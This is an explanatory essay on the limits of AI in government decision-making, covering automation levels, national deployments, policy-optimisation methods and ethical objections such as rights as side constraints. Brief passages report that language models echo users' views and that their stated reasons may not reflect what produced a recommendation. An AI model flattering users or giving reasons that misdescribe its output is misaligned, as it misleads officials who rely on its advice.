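# Limits of AI-based political decision-making: human control, ethics and legality

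## What it means for an AI system to make a political decision

AI-based political decision-making is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) systems to prepare, recommend or take decisions for which a government is responsible. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for a law on AI defined an AI system as software that generates content, predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives defined by humans. How much an official still has to decide varies widely with the type of output. A minister who receives letters sorted by an AI system still has nearly everything to decide, but no official makes a decision about a pensioner whose payment is cut automatically after a program recalculates the entitlement.

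Governments tried to use computers in their work before current AI systems existed. Between 1971 and 1973 Chile's government built Project Cybersyn, a computer system to help manage the national economy, and tax agencies spent decades trying to automate the rule-bound parts of their work. Current systems can also read and write prose, which makes up much of government business, such as consultation replies, briefing notes, draft regulations and cabinet papers. This has brought AI closer to executive decisions, the choices that a government, minister or agency makes under powers from a constitution or statute.

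### Policies, individual cases and preparation

Choosing a policy means deciding what will apply to everyone. The British government did this in 2025 when it chose to abolish Ofwat, the economic regulator of the water companies in England and Wales. An official or a program that works out how many hours of home care a patient gets is instead applying an existing rule to one person.

Before anyone makes a political decision, someone has to read the replies to a consultation, compare the options and write the draft. AI now does some of this work in several countries. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) collects examples. The Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments so that staff can compare them faster. New Zealand's parliamentary drafting office tested AI for writing first drafts of the notes that explain a bill clause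 by clause. In the United States, a Department of Transportation lawyer described a plan to use Google's Gemini model to write supporting text for federal rules.

When a rule is clear, an auditor can check an individual decision against it, for example by using the rule and a patient's file to work out whether the patient got the right number of hours of care. Policy choices cannot be checked this way, because two competent ministers dividing the same money between cheaper water and cleaner rivers can weigh those goals differently without either making a mistake. A system's good record in applying rules to people is therefore weak evidence that it should choose between policies.

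These boundaries are not always clear, though. A formula that sets home-care hours for every patient in a state is a policy, even if the people who wrote it called it something else. Preparation is also hard to separate from the decision itself. As Stokel-Walker points out, once officials use a tool to filter the public's replies for a consequential decision, the filtering method becomes part of the decision. If the software misses a theme and no checker notices, the minister never hears of it.

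### Legality, discretion, legitimacy and accountability

Whether a government may hand any of this work to a machine depends on four ideas from law and political theory.

Legality means that decision-makers act within their powers, respect rights, follow procedure and fulfil their duty to give reasons. If only parliament can close a water regulator, a minister who closes it by letter acts unlawfully, even if water quality then improves.

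Discretion is the freedom the law gives an official to choose between several lawful decisions. If a statute allows a licence fee of £50 to £100, a minister who sets it at £70 and a successor who sets it at £90 both act lawfully. Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis (2021), in *Human Control and Discretion in AI-driven Decision-making in Government*, note that an authority must give reasons for how it used its discretion, and that its measure must be proportionate, meaning suited to the goal, no more intrusive than necessary, and not excessive in relation to what it achieves. They also warn that where the law calls for a judgement on each case, using a program that applies one uniform rule to all cases may be a misuse of discretion, and so unlawful.

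Legitimacy gives a government the right to decide for the people it governs, which is distinct from the ability to decide well. A panel of foreign economists might design a better tax code than an elected parliament, but it would still have no right to impose it.

Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and bear the consequences. A transport minister who raises the speed limit has to answer in parliament if deaths go up, and may lose office. Mitrou and colleagues hold that this duty stays with humans even when they had little control over the system. This puts them in a difficult position, because even the developers of software that keeps learning while in operation may be unable to predict or explain its output. Impact assessments and public registers of algorithms exist partly to make it possible to identify the person responsible.

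### The degrees of automation

The lowest degree is analysis, in which the system describes material but proposes nothing. For example, Consult, a tool the British government built for its own officials, groups replies to a public consultation by theme.

A system can also rank options. The Flemish child-care agency Kind en Gezin uses predictions to pick out day-care services that may need further inspection. The predictions in effect set an order of priority, but an inspector still has to visit and judge each service. Similarly, a system could give a minister a list of five flood-defence schemes, ranked from best to worst.

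When an AI system gives a minister a single recommendation instead of a ranking, the minister no longer sees the other options. The United Arab Emirates has moved towards this kind of advice. In September 2026 its cabinet approved the Cabinet AI Advisor, a set of 32 specialised AI advisors that assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each matter before the cabinet and present recommendations (WAM, *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, sets out three messages*, 2026). Analyses, rankings and recommendations are all automated advice, which a human office-holder may accept or reject.

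Full automation means that the system's output takes effect without a human deciding the individual case. Arkansas came close to this when, according to Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, it replaced nurses with an algorithm that assessed how much home care disabled people should receive. Across Arkansas and Idaho, they report, people with cerebral palsy, quadriplegia or multiple sclerosis lost between 20% and 50% of their care overnight, until courts ordered a halt.

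A human-in-the-loop arrangement falls between recommendation and full automation, and requires a person to approve each output before it takes effect. It can look identical to a recommendation on an organisation chart. In practice, a recommendation goes nowhere until someone takes it up, whereas the person in the loop only has to approve a finished decision. Neither label guarantees meaningful human control, which requires that the person can understand, judge and change the outcome.

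Mitrou and colleagues would allow full automation only where the law leaves little or no discretion and nobody can reasonably expect harm to individuals or groups. They want more human control where relevant information is unstructured or unknown in advance, where it is unclear which law applies, or where someone must balance competing values, rights and interests. Their argument is legal rather than empirical, but it fairly clearly implies that most cabinet decisions need more human control, since cabinets mostly balance competing interests.

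The notorious failures of automation in government also involve decisions about individuals, repeated on a vast scale. Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister for digital transformation, cite two more examples in an April 2026 comment piece. Dutch authorities relied on a self-learning system and wrongly accused roughly 35,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. Australia's Robodebt scheme pursued 433,000 welfare recipients for A$1.7 billion in supposed debts. These cases are strong evidence about what happens when people cannot contest an automated decision, but only indirect evidence about what happens when a minister reads automated advice.

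### Consult and the water review

The UK government's AI tool Consult is in use, and its best-known job contributed to the decision to abolish Ofwat. According to the government's own figures in *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

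The Independent Water Commission (2025), which ran the review, described a more limited role for Consult. Of its 50,114 responses, 48,345 came through four campaigns organised by pressure groups. Two of these campaigns, with 4,146 responses between them, did not follow the commission's questionnaire, and it considered them separately. The commission's staff tallied the multiple-choice answers and used Consult to help identify themes in the open-text ones. Policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and campaign groups, which were the most likely to contain a detailed argument. The commission then wrote the recommendations, and ministers made the decisions.

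The claim that Consult matches human accuracy needs some care. Officials compared its output with the work of two groups of experts. It agreed with at least one group almost 83% of the time, while the two groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. The comparison is uneven because Consult had two chances to match and each human group had one. A tool that copied the first group's answers would have scored 100%. The notes at the end of the press release give fairer figures in the form of F1 scores, which combine how many of a reviewer's labels the tool found with how many of the tool's labels the reviewer shared. Consult scored 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other. This is still a good result for sorting text, but Consult's lead is much smaller on this measure.

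The tool is projected to save 75,000 working days a year, worth £20 million, on consultations across government. Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society, a British research body on parliament, told Stokel-Walker that people must still check whether the themes and sentiment it produces are accurate. She also wants officials to declare when and how they have used it.

### Ukraine's impact tables

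Ukraine is testing AI analysis that comes one step closer to the decision itself. Oleksandr Borniakov, the acting minister for digital transformation, described the trial in an April 2026 interview quoted in Minfin's *ШІ допомагає аналізувати робочі проєкти та ініціативи Кабміну* (2026). Officials enter every government decision, and the system produces a table showing who gains from it and whether the effect on citizens and on business is positive, neutral or negative. An act might be marked negative for citizens and positive for business. Borniakov said nobody can yet rely on the information, "but we are testing".

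He expects that the prime minister and the speaker of parliament will one day receive such a brief on every government decision and every bill, but so far the working part is a report that goes to him. 24 Kanal's *Майбутнє без помилок* adds that the ministry leaves the final decision to a human, and that AI models could in principle propose versions of the state budget, for instance one that delivers 2% growth, preserves military spending and raises soldiers' pay. Such a budget would be a recommendation on the central political question of any government's year. The tables are already less neutral than they look, because someone has to define what counts as "negative for citizens" when an act helps some citizens and hurts others.

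### The Emirates' plans

The largest claims come from the United Arab Emirates. On 23 April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI systems carry out a chain of steps towards a goal, whereas a chatbot answers one question. The Dubai Media Office's official text, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". Critics seized on its phrase "without human intervention", but the prime minister was describing what AI models can do today. In the next sentence he called AI an "executive partner to support decisions". Khaleej Times' *Sheikh Mohammed announces 50% of UAE govt services to run on AI* (2026) carried a blunter version, in which AI "is no longer a tool"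 and "analyses, decides, executes".

These formulations describe different degrees of automation, and the government has not published a list of which decisions would take effect without an official's involvement. It will, however, assess ministers and directors general partly on how fast they adopt the technology, a standard that Ramos and Stojmenova Duh dismiss as a vendor's metric.

Most of what followed concerns services to individuals. In May the cabinet approved a first package for citizens, residents and businesses, put ministers in charge of the teams that will carry it out, and launched training for 80,000 federal employees, according to the Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. According to WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026), the first phase involved building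 skills, surveying government services and setting priorities, and the projects themselves had not yet launched by September.

In June 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would join the cabinet and the boards of all federal entities and government companies from January 2026, in a purely advisory role (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade*). Albania later gave an AI system the title of minister. Middle East AI News, a trade newsletter, reported successful trials with the UAE cabinet before the announcement but gave no results.

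It is hard to establish what the system has done since January 2026. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's one-sentence official entry, *National Artificial Intelligence System*, lists it in the present tense as an advisory member of all federal boards. The Cabinet AI Advisor was then approved in September, which seems odd if an AI adviser had supposedly held its seat for eight months. WAM did not explain whether the new adviser replaces the earlier system, extends it or renames it.

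At the same meeting the cabinet approved a system for issuing cabinet decisions with the support of agentic AI, for continuity and speed. This comes closest to giving AI a part in the decision itself, but the published description, "within a governed framework", does not specify which steps a minister must take in person. Mohammed Alketbi, an Emirati specialist in agentic AI, said in WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026) that such systems would not replace ministerial judgement or accountability. He was speaking as a participant in a national experts programme, and was giving an assurance about the design rather than reporting how ministers use the system.

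On 25 November 2026 the cabinet approved the strategy for the whole project. According to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), the target is to move half of operations, services and procedures to "models supported by Agentic AI", which is milder than the April wording and easier to meet. The most concrete product so far is Mira, an agent that finds the right government service for users and guides them through the transaction. WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid witnesses launch of new UAE Government services model* (2026) explains that in some services users will check their details and confirm the request before it goes through. Mira's first services will open in March 2027, eleven months into the two-year period.

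## How an algorithm arrives at a policy recommendation

An automated policy recommendation may come from either of two very different kinds of program. An optimising system scores every option with a formula and ranks the options by score. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Gemini, writes its recommendation as text and may not compute a score. Optimising systems are easier to follow, because people have to write down each step before the program can run.

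### From data to a ranked list

Suppose a government wants to limit an epidemic and has three measures to choose from. Measure A imposes restrictions on the whole country. Measure B imposes restrictions only in certain districts, whose residents mostly belong to one ethnic minority. Measure C relies on voluntary precautions, with sick pay for people who stay at home.

The system starts from data, such as hospital records and the start and end dates of earlier restrictions. Its builders use the data to fit a predictive model, a program that takes a measure and the current state of the epidemic and returns a forecast. Suppose the model forecasts that measure A would avoid 10,000 hospital admissions and cost 900 million euros, B would avoid 8,000 and cost 300 million, and C would avoid 5,000 and cost 200 million.

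These forecasts don't yet rank anything, since A is best for the hospitals and C is cheapest. To get a ranking, someone has to supply an objective function, the formula that tells the system which outcomes count and how much. A simple one is:

score = v × admissions avoided − cost

Here v is the amount the government is willing to spend to avoid one hospital admission. Hospital accounts can show what treating a patient costs, but not how much more sparing someone a serious illness is worth, so a person has to choose v. With v at 100,000 euros, the scores are as follows.

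| Measure | Admissions avoided | Cost (million euros) | Score at v = 100,000 (million euros) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: general restrictions | 10,000 | 900 | 100 |
| B: restrictions in certain districts | 8,000 | 300 | 500 |
| C: voluntary measures with sick pay | 5,000 | 200 | 300 |

The system ranks B first, and B stays first across a wide range of v. B avoids 3,000 more admissions than C for an extra 100 million euros, so it ranks above C once v is above about 33,333 euros. A avoids 2,000 more admissions than B for an extra 600 million euros, so it ranks above B only when v is above 300,000 euros. Two ministers who value an avoided admission at 40,000 and 280,000 euros would therefore get the same recommendation. But the formula has no term for who bears the restrictions, so no choice of v can determine whether B is morally acceptable or lawful.

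With three options, the system can compute every score, but real problems are much larger. Meyerson, Francon and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Potential of Global Human Expertise*, put the number of possible 90-day schedules of Covid-19 restrictions for a single region at about 1 followed by 620 zeros. No computer can check them all, so a search procedure tries some schedules, keeps the better ones and varies them. It may never find the best schedule.

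The recommendation also depends on which options the government lists. If it added "do nothing", which avoids no admissions and costs nothing, that option would score zero and beat all three measures whenever v was below 37,500 euros. C would then never come first, because it beats B only at values of v where C's score is negative.

### Penalties and hard constraints

Officials who object to the unequal treatment in B can change the system to either subtract a penalty from B's score or exclude B.

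A penalty of 150 million euros lowers B to 350 million, still ahead of C at 300 million. For C to overtake B at this v, the penalty must exceed 200 million. Even then, a later revision of v may reverse the order. With a penalty of 250 million, C ranks first at v = 100,000, but at v = 150,000 B ranks first again with 650 million, against 600 million for A and 550 million for C. However large the penalty for unequal treatment, a large enough benefit will outweigh it.

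A hard constraint removes an option altogether, however well it scores. With B excluded, C ranks first at v = 100,000. Its score is 200 million lower than B's, even though it costs the government 100 million less, because it avoids 3,000 fewer admissions, worth 300 million at this v. A minister can use the 200 million difference in score to decide whether excluding B is worth it.

Excluding B by name is easy in a list of three options, but a program searching thousands of combinations of districts might well find a near-copy of B with slightly different boundaries. The constraint would therefore need a general definition of unequal treatment.

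Officials can also run the system without choosing v in advance. It then treats admissions and cost as separate objectives and returns the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option beats on both. All three measures in the example are on the front, since each step from C to B to A avoids more admissions at a higher cost. The minister then chooses the trade-off, but the front doesn't show any difference in kind between B and the other two.

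### Evolutionary search for Covid-19 measures

In *From Prediction to Prescription* (2020), Miikkulainen, Francon and colleagues from the technology company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin used a Pareto front in an early attempt to automate pandemic policy. They built two neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers.

The first network, the predictor, forecast new cases. The researchers trained it on confirmed cases and on an Oxford University record of eight kinds of restriction, from school closures to travel controls, each graded by strictness. The predictor used the previous 21 days of case growth and restrictions to predict the next day's growth. The researchers could extend the forecast to 180 days by feeding each prediction back in as input. They also built in the assumption that making a restriction stricter never makes it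 less effective.

The other network, the prescriptor, took recent case growth and returned a strictness level for each of the eight restrictions. Nobody knew the correct answers, so the researchers could not train it on examples and used an evolutionary algorithm instead. They started with 250 random networks, used the predictor to estimate what would happen if countries followed each one, kept the best, and combined and slightly altered them to make the next generation. After 110 generations, or about 72 hours on one computer, they had a range of prescriptors, from one that imposed every restriction at full strength to one that lifted them all at once, after which predicted cases soared. The researchers left the choice among them to a human decision-maker.

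In the middle of the front, the prescriptors tended to keep restrictions on schools and workplaces long after lifting the others. Some alternated, opening workplaces one week and partly closing them the next. Miikkulainen and colleagues call this a creative solution, but point out that it was the only one available. The network could not recommend masks, better ventilation or outdoor classes, because its eight outputs did not include them. The researchers presented the work as a proof of concept, and no government was yet using the system in its decision-making.

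The method led to the XPRIZE Pandemic Response Challenge of 2020 and 2021, in which 102 teams from 23 countries submitted 169 prescriptors covering 12 kinds of restriction. Meyerson and colleagues later trained a neural network to imitate each submission and used the imitations as the starting population for further breeding. The bred networks achieved both fewer predicted cases and less strictness than about three quarters of the best trade-offs among the imitations.

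A region cannot follow several plans at once, so the competition used a predictor to score them. The same predictor then guided the breeding and scored the results. The experiment is therefore good evidence that combining experts' plans raises the score, but weaker evidence that the combined plans would have prevented more infections, because the breeding would also have favoured any plan that scored well because of a mistake in the predictor.

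*Discovering Effective Policies for Land-Use Planning with Neuroevolution* (2023) applies the same method to land use and reports that the competition also led to Project Resilience. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, hosts this effort to build a public AI service for environmental, health and similar problems.

### The AI Economist

Taxes are a harder case because people change how they work and earn in response to them. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) therefore simulates both the taxpayers and the government. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward.

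The simulated economy was a small grid on which four or ten agents gathered stone and wood, traded and built houses over ten tax years. Each agent's reward rose with its after-tax income and fell with the work it did. At the start of each year, a planner set the tax rate for each income bracket, and its reward was a measure of social welfare. The best tax rates and the agents' best behaviour depend on each other, which makes this kind of training unstable. The researchers dealt with this by training the agents under random taxes before letting the planner optimise.

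To check the method, the researchers ran it on a much simpler economy for which the economist Emmanuel Saez had derived a formula for the optimal tax. The planner arrived at almost the same rates as the formula. On the grid, it did better than the formula on two measures of welfare. On the first, an average of the agents' well-being that gave more weight to those with low incomes, it scored 8% higher with four agents and 2% higher with ten. On the second, equality multiplied by productivity, it scored 12% higher with four agents and 8.6% higher with ten. With four agents, the planner set its highest rates on middle incomes. The researchers could not explain intuitively why its tax schedules looked as they did.

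The choice of objective function also changed how the existing taxes ranked. Saez's tax always beat a simplified version of the US federal tax on the weighted average, but often lost to it on equality times productivity. An official who reported only one of these rankings would leave out that the result depends on the objective function chosen.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the planner's advantage depends on people having no responses beyond those in the simulation. The agents found one way to avoid tax, by shifting income between years, but they could not emigrate or vote the planner out of office. Zheng and colleagues wrote that their results were not ready for use as real policy.

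### Democratic AI

In both of those projects, the researchers chose what to maximise. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) tried to let people's votes decide it instead. The team, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, set up an online game for groups of four. In each of ten rounds, players chose how many of their coins to pay into a common fund, which grew by 60%. A redistribution scheme determined how much each player got back. One player started every round with 10 coins, and the others started with between 2 and 10, depending on the group.

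The researchers recorded people playing and trained neural networks to imitate their play and their votes. They then used reinforcement learning to design the scheme that won the most votes from these virtual players. Finally, new groups of people played under this scheme and a rival one, then voted on which to use for a last round with real money at stake.

The designed scheme won 66.2% of the votes against an equal split and 60.8% against a scheme that paid players in proportion to what they put in. Its closest competitor paid players according to the fraction of their own coins they contributed, so a poor player who gave everything did as well as a rich player who gave everything. Against that scheme, the designed one won 54.5% of the votes overall. It won 47.4% in the most unequal groups, which is not reliably different from a tie. The two schemes were similar, except that the designed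 one gave almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins.

The team also trained a version on virtual players that maximised their own earnings. In unequal groups, this version paid out mostly to the three poorer players. The richest player then stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. 57.2% of people preferred the version trained on human behaviour. So a mistaken model of human behaviour can make a policy worse even when the objective stays the same.

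Votes are probably easier to defend as an objective than a formula the researchers picked. But voting might still allow measure B in the epidemic example, because most voters might live outside the restricted districts. A four-player game also has no parties, history or lasting minority. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) describes a follow-up in which a network divides a shared resource among players, who then decide whether to replenish it.

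### How language models produce policy advice

More recent work on simulated taxation has replaced the purpose-built networks with language models. *TaxAgent* (2025) uses them both to simulate how people respond to a tax and to design the tax. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) also used a language model as both taxpayer and planner. They had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, play up to 100 workers, each with a short written biography based on US census data. The planner received a list of past tax rates and the welfare they had produced, and replied with changes to the rates. The researchers claim in their abstract that the planner's rates produce higher welfare than Saez's formula, but in their introduction they claim only similar welfare.

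Even here, the objective is a formula and the simulation computes the score. A ministry that asks a language model to choose between measures A, B and C supplies no formula. The model generates its answer piece by piece from patterns it learned from large amounts of text and from people's ratings of earlier answers. If it recommends C, the reason may be a learned pattern that amounts to a low v, a learned tendency to avoid restrictions on minorities, or the order in which the question listed the measures. The ministry can only try to infer the reason from the model's answers, for example by repeating the question with a steadily lower cost for A until the recommendation changes.

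A language model can also write and run code, so it could build an optimising system like the one above and report the ranking. Officials could inspect the formula, but the model would have supplied v unless they had specified it themselves.

The wording of a question can also affect the recommendation. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024), in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, reviewed studies of political bias in language models. Models fine-tuned to avoid harmful output leaned towards progressive and libertarian positions when researchers made them choose between fixed answers, but mostly gave balanced replies when people asked in their own words. When given the role of a Republican or a Democrat, the models readily produced that side's opinions. The review also reports that models tend to echo the user's views, because human raters reward agreement during training.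 The models studied are now several generations old, so these findings are a poor guide to which way a current model leans, but they give a minister's office a reason not to reveal its preferred answer in the question.

Karten and colleagues measured how much a single instruction could affect a planner's results. Their prompt contained one sentence telling the planner to try new tax rates and another telling it to settle on rates that had worked. With both sentences, the planner reached 84.9% of the best attainable welfare. In the same economy, it reached 77.9% without the first sentence and 63.0% without the second. Because the model was small and the sentences guided a long search, the result does not show how far a large model's policy advice would shift if an official rephrased a question.

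In the epidemic example, anyone can recompute the scores and see why B came first. A language model, however, generates its reasons the same way it generates its recommendation, as text that fits what came before, so the reasons may not describe what produced the recommendation.

One of the simulated workers in *LLM Economist* is an entrepreneur earning about $180,000. According to the text generated for this worker, 68 cents of the next dollar remain after tax, above a target of 65, the overall tax rate is below 25%, and government spending seems inefficient. The verdict is that the worker is satisfied, though the complaint about spending would have suited the opposite verdict just as well. A reader can check the arithmetic but can't tell from the text whether it led to the verdict.

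A researcher could test this by raising the tax until only 60 cents remained. If the verdict were still "satisfied", the 65-cent target could not have been the real reason. Officials can test a policy memo the same way, by changing a fact it cites as decisive and asking for the recommendation again.

### Where errors enter

Tretter (2025), in *Opportunities and challenges of AI-systems in political decision-making contexts*, uses the pandemic to describe several ways automated advice can go wrong. One is that the designers leave out an outcome. A system that considers only the economy, hospital occupancy and deaths may recommend measures that seriously damage education or widen inequality. In the epidemic example, suppose B closes schools in the restricted districts and the lost teaching is worth 250 million euros. If the designers had counted that loss, B's score at v = 100,000 would be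 250 million and C, which closes no schools, would come first.

Designers may also include an outcome but measure it by a proxy, something easier to observe. Miikkulainen and colleagues had no good data on what each restriction cost the economy, so they added up the restrictions' strictness levels instead. One step up in school closures therefore counted the same as one step up in travel controls, whether in Switzerland or India. They also used confirmed cases, which depend on how much a country tests. Death counts are generally thought more reliable, but they were smaller and less smooth.

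Sparse data are a particular problem for minorities. Tretter notes that marginalised communities had higher rates of infection and death from Covid-19 but were underrepresented in the surveys. The forecast for measure B could have the same problem, since it depends on how the epidemic spreads among the people for whom the least data exist.

A forecast can also fail because conditions differ from those in the data. When the Covid-19 researchers ran their predictor for Italy from 16 March 2020, it forecast far fewer cases under lockdown than the country actually had. They suggest that Italians may not yet have been following the rules strictly, and may have been older and more susceptible than people elsewhere. Most of the training data came from a later stage of the pandemic, when people may have kept their distance more carefully. Tretter adds that a new variant or a vaccine can also make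 a forecast inaccurate.

All of these errors make a forecast less certain, and a ranked list can hide that uncertainty. In the epidemic example, B loses its lead at v = 100,000 if it avoids fewer than 6,000 admissions instead of the predicted 8,000. If the plausible range runs from 5,000 to 9,000, B may well not be the best measure, but the table shows only a score of 500 million. Searching over many options tends to make this problem worse, because the top-ranked option is likely to be one whose benefits the predictor has overestimated.

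Miikkulainen and colleagues may have handled uncertainty more carefully than many builders of such systems would, but their work still shows how large it can be. In a two-week test on 20 countries, their predictor missed the total number of new cases by 42% on average, compared with 64% for the best of the simpler methods they tried. However, they used the predictor to judge policies over 180 days, a much longer period than the test covered.

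The band of uncertainty they drew around their forecasts widened sharply for policies with few restrictions, but it covered only the middle half of the simulated outcomes. They had checked the method behind it on the 17 countries where the predictor was already most accurate, after removing days with extreme growth.

Tretter worries most about what happens when such a forecast reaches a politician. He argues that people often overlook the remaining uncertainty or fail to disclose it, and that an AI system with a reputation for accuracy can create an illusion of certainty. His article is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this happens or how far officials defer to the advice. One simple precaution is to report the point at which the ranking would change. A minister who knows that B falls behind C if fewer than 6,000 admissions are avoided can ask the epidemiologists how likely that is.

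## Why a high-scoring policy can be morally unacceptable

In the epidemic example, measure B restricts only certain districts, whose residents mostly belong to one ethnic minority. Many people would think it wrong to adopt B even if the forecasts were exactly right and B did produce the highest score. Philosophers worked out most of the reasons long before current AI, in arguments against utilitarianism, the view that the right policy is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. An objective function may measure something other than well-being, but any formula that adds up everyone's gains and losses has the same problems.

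### Adding up gains and losses

A person who lets a dentist drill a tooth accepts pain now to avoid worse pain later. This makes sense because the same person bears the pain and gets the benefit. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls argued that utilitarians treat a whole society as if it were one such person, and so ignore the separateness of persons. His objection can be set out like this:

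1. A gain makes up for a person's loss only if that person receives the gain.
2. A policy that maximises a total treats one person's loss as made up whenever other people gain more.
3. So a high total does not justify the policy to the people who lose by it.

Under policy B, residents of the restricted districts lose income and freedom of movement, while people elsewhere get some of the protection without the restrictions. The score combines these gains and losses into a large net gain, which no single person receives.

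Governments have to weigh some people's gains against other people's losses, so this argument would go too far if it ruled out all such weighing. A new hospital in one town may mean a longer journey for patients from another, and a government that let every loser veto a policy could do very little. Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. He thought they would accept economic inequalities only if these also benefited the worst-off, which does not give every loser a veto. People who lose out over the hospital may gain from the next decision, but a minority that bears the restrictions in every outbreak can't expect its losses to even out in this way.

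Designers can change the formula to give extra weight to people who are badly off, as one version of the AI Economist did for low incomes, or to maximise the position of the worst-off group. Extra weight helps, but enough small gains for other people will still outweigh a serious loss. The second approach avoids this, but someone then has to define the groups, and B may look quite different when people are grouped by income rather than by ethnicity.

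The government could also compensate the residents. Economists often count a policy as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do. Actually paying them would probably answer Rawls's objection better than new weights would, but it would not satisfy a resident who thinks the government had no right to confine her.

### Rights as limits and rights as weights

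In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick distinguished two ways in which rights can affect a decision. They can act as weights, so that each violation counts against an option and the decision-maker chooses the option with the least serious violations overall. Or they can act as limits, which Nozick called side constraints, and rule out certain actions whatever those actions would achieve. Suppose a mob is about to burn down part of a town, and officials can calm it by punishing someone they know to be innocent. If rights are only weights, the officials should punish the innocent person, since one violation prevents many, but if rights are limits, the officials may not do so.

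Ronald Dworkin made a related argument in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), where he described rights as trumps. On his view, a person with a right can defeat a policy even if it would make the community as a whole better off. He also pointed out that people have preferences about how others should live as well as about their own lives. If many voters simply want the minority confined, a system that maximises satisfied preferences will count their prejudice as a benefit of B.

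The argument from rights has three premises:

1. People have rights against some kinds of treatment, such as confinement because of their ethnic origin.
2. Such a right excludes an action even when the action would bring a greater overall benefit.
3. An objective function treats a violation, if it counts it at all, as a cost that other benefits can outweigh.
4. So an option can have the highest score and still be one that the government may not choose.

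As an engineer will point out, hard constraints can make the third premise irrelevant. A hard constraint is almost identical to Nozick's side constraint, and the right one prevents the system from choosing B. The argument therefore rules out unlimited optimisation, but not optimisation within limits.

Someone still has to choose the limits, because a system that searches for higher scores will never add them itself. Adding a limit can never raise the best available score and often lowers it. If the ministry responsible for ending the epidemic writes the list of limits, it has a reason to keep the list short and to define unequal treatment narrowly. People disagree about which rights are limits and how far they extend, and someone still has to settle these disagreements before the limits can be coded, perhaps in a meeting with a software supplier.

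Rights can also conflict. Suppose officials program three limits into the system: no restrictions that single out an ethnic group, no general confinement of healthy people, and no hospital so full that it turns patients away. The first limit excludes measure B, and the second excludes the nationwide restrictions of measure A. If the voluntary precautions of measure C would leave the hospitals too full, the third excludes C, and the system has no measure left to recommend. Doing nothing would also break the third limit, because the hospitals would fill up.

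A programmer could rank the three limits so that the system drops the least important first, or replace them with penalties, which would turn the rights back into weights. Nozick left open whether side constraints may be violated to avoid a catastrophe. Dworkin accepted that a government may override a right when doing so prevents a catastrophe or protects a competing right. A programmer could code the catastrophe exception as a threshold that excludes B unless a certain number of lives depend on it, but someone would have to choose and defend the number. Officials who face the conflict can at least look for an option nobody listed, such as borrowing beds from a neighbouring region.

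### Burdens that reach a group through proxies

Measure B singles out the minority only indirectly, by selecting districts. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) calls this kind of feature a proxy, meaning that it looks neutral but correlates with a protected characteristic. A postcode, for example, may correlate with nationality or ethnicity.

The objection starts from the premise that a government wrongs people if it burdens them because of their origin or poverty without a very good reason. The second premise is that a formula can place the same burden on the same people by using features that tend to go with origin or poverty. A system that searches for high scores will use any such feature that raises the score, even if its builders haven't noticed the connection. A high-scoring policy can therefore wrong a group even if nobody intended it and the group appears nowhere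 in the program. Equality law has its own tests for such cases, but the moral objection doesn't depend on them.

A defender of B might answer that infections are higher in the chosen districts. If so, the restrictions have a medical purpose, and the objection is weaker. But the defender would still have to show that a less unequal measure would not be enough, and that officials would restrict a wealthy district with the same infection rate.

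### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how a scoring system can burden people because of their origin and poverty. According to official documents, however, much of the harm came from harsh recovery rules. Many accounts blame the algorithm for all of it. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, for example, date the system's wrongful accusations to 2021 and list dual nationality among its risk factors, but the official documents contradict both claims.

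From 2005, Dutch parents received childcare benefit as an advance based on their own estimate of their income, and the tax office's benefits department later reclaimed any overpayment. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), the report of an inquiry by the lower house of parliament, the Council of State had advised the cabinet in 2004 to include a hardship clause, which would have let officials depart from the rules in distressing cases. The cabinet refused, essentially because a department with so many payments to make would have to work like a machine.

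Officials then took an all-or-nothing approach, under which parents could lose their right to the benefit for a long period over a small flaw in an application. Van Nispen (2024), who chaired a later inquiry, said this was partly due to an article of the law that the legislature had left unclear. Parents whom officials accused of intent or gross negligence could not get a payment plan. Neither the all-or-nothing approach nor the exclusion from payment plans required an algorithm, and the administrative courts upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

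The department began using its risk model in April 2013. State secretary Alexandra van Huffelen explained how it worked in a letter to parliament in November 2021 (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2021). Staff trained the model on thousands of applications they had already found to be correct or incorrect. Every month, before payments went out, it scored each new or changed application from 0 to 1 for the risk of errors. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2.

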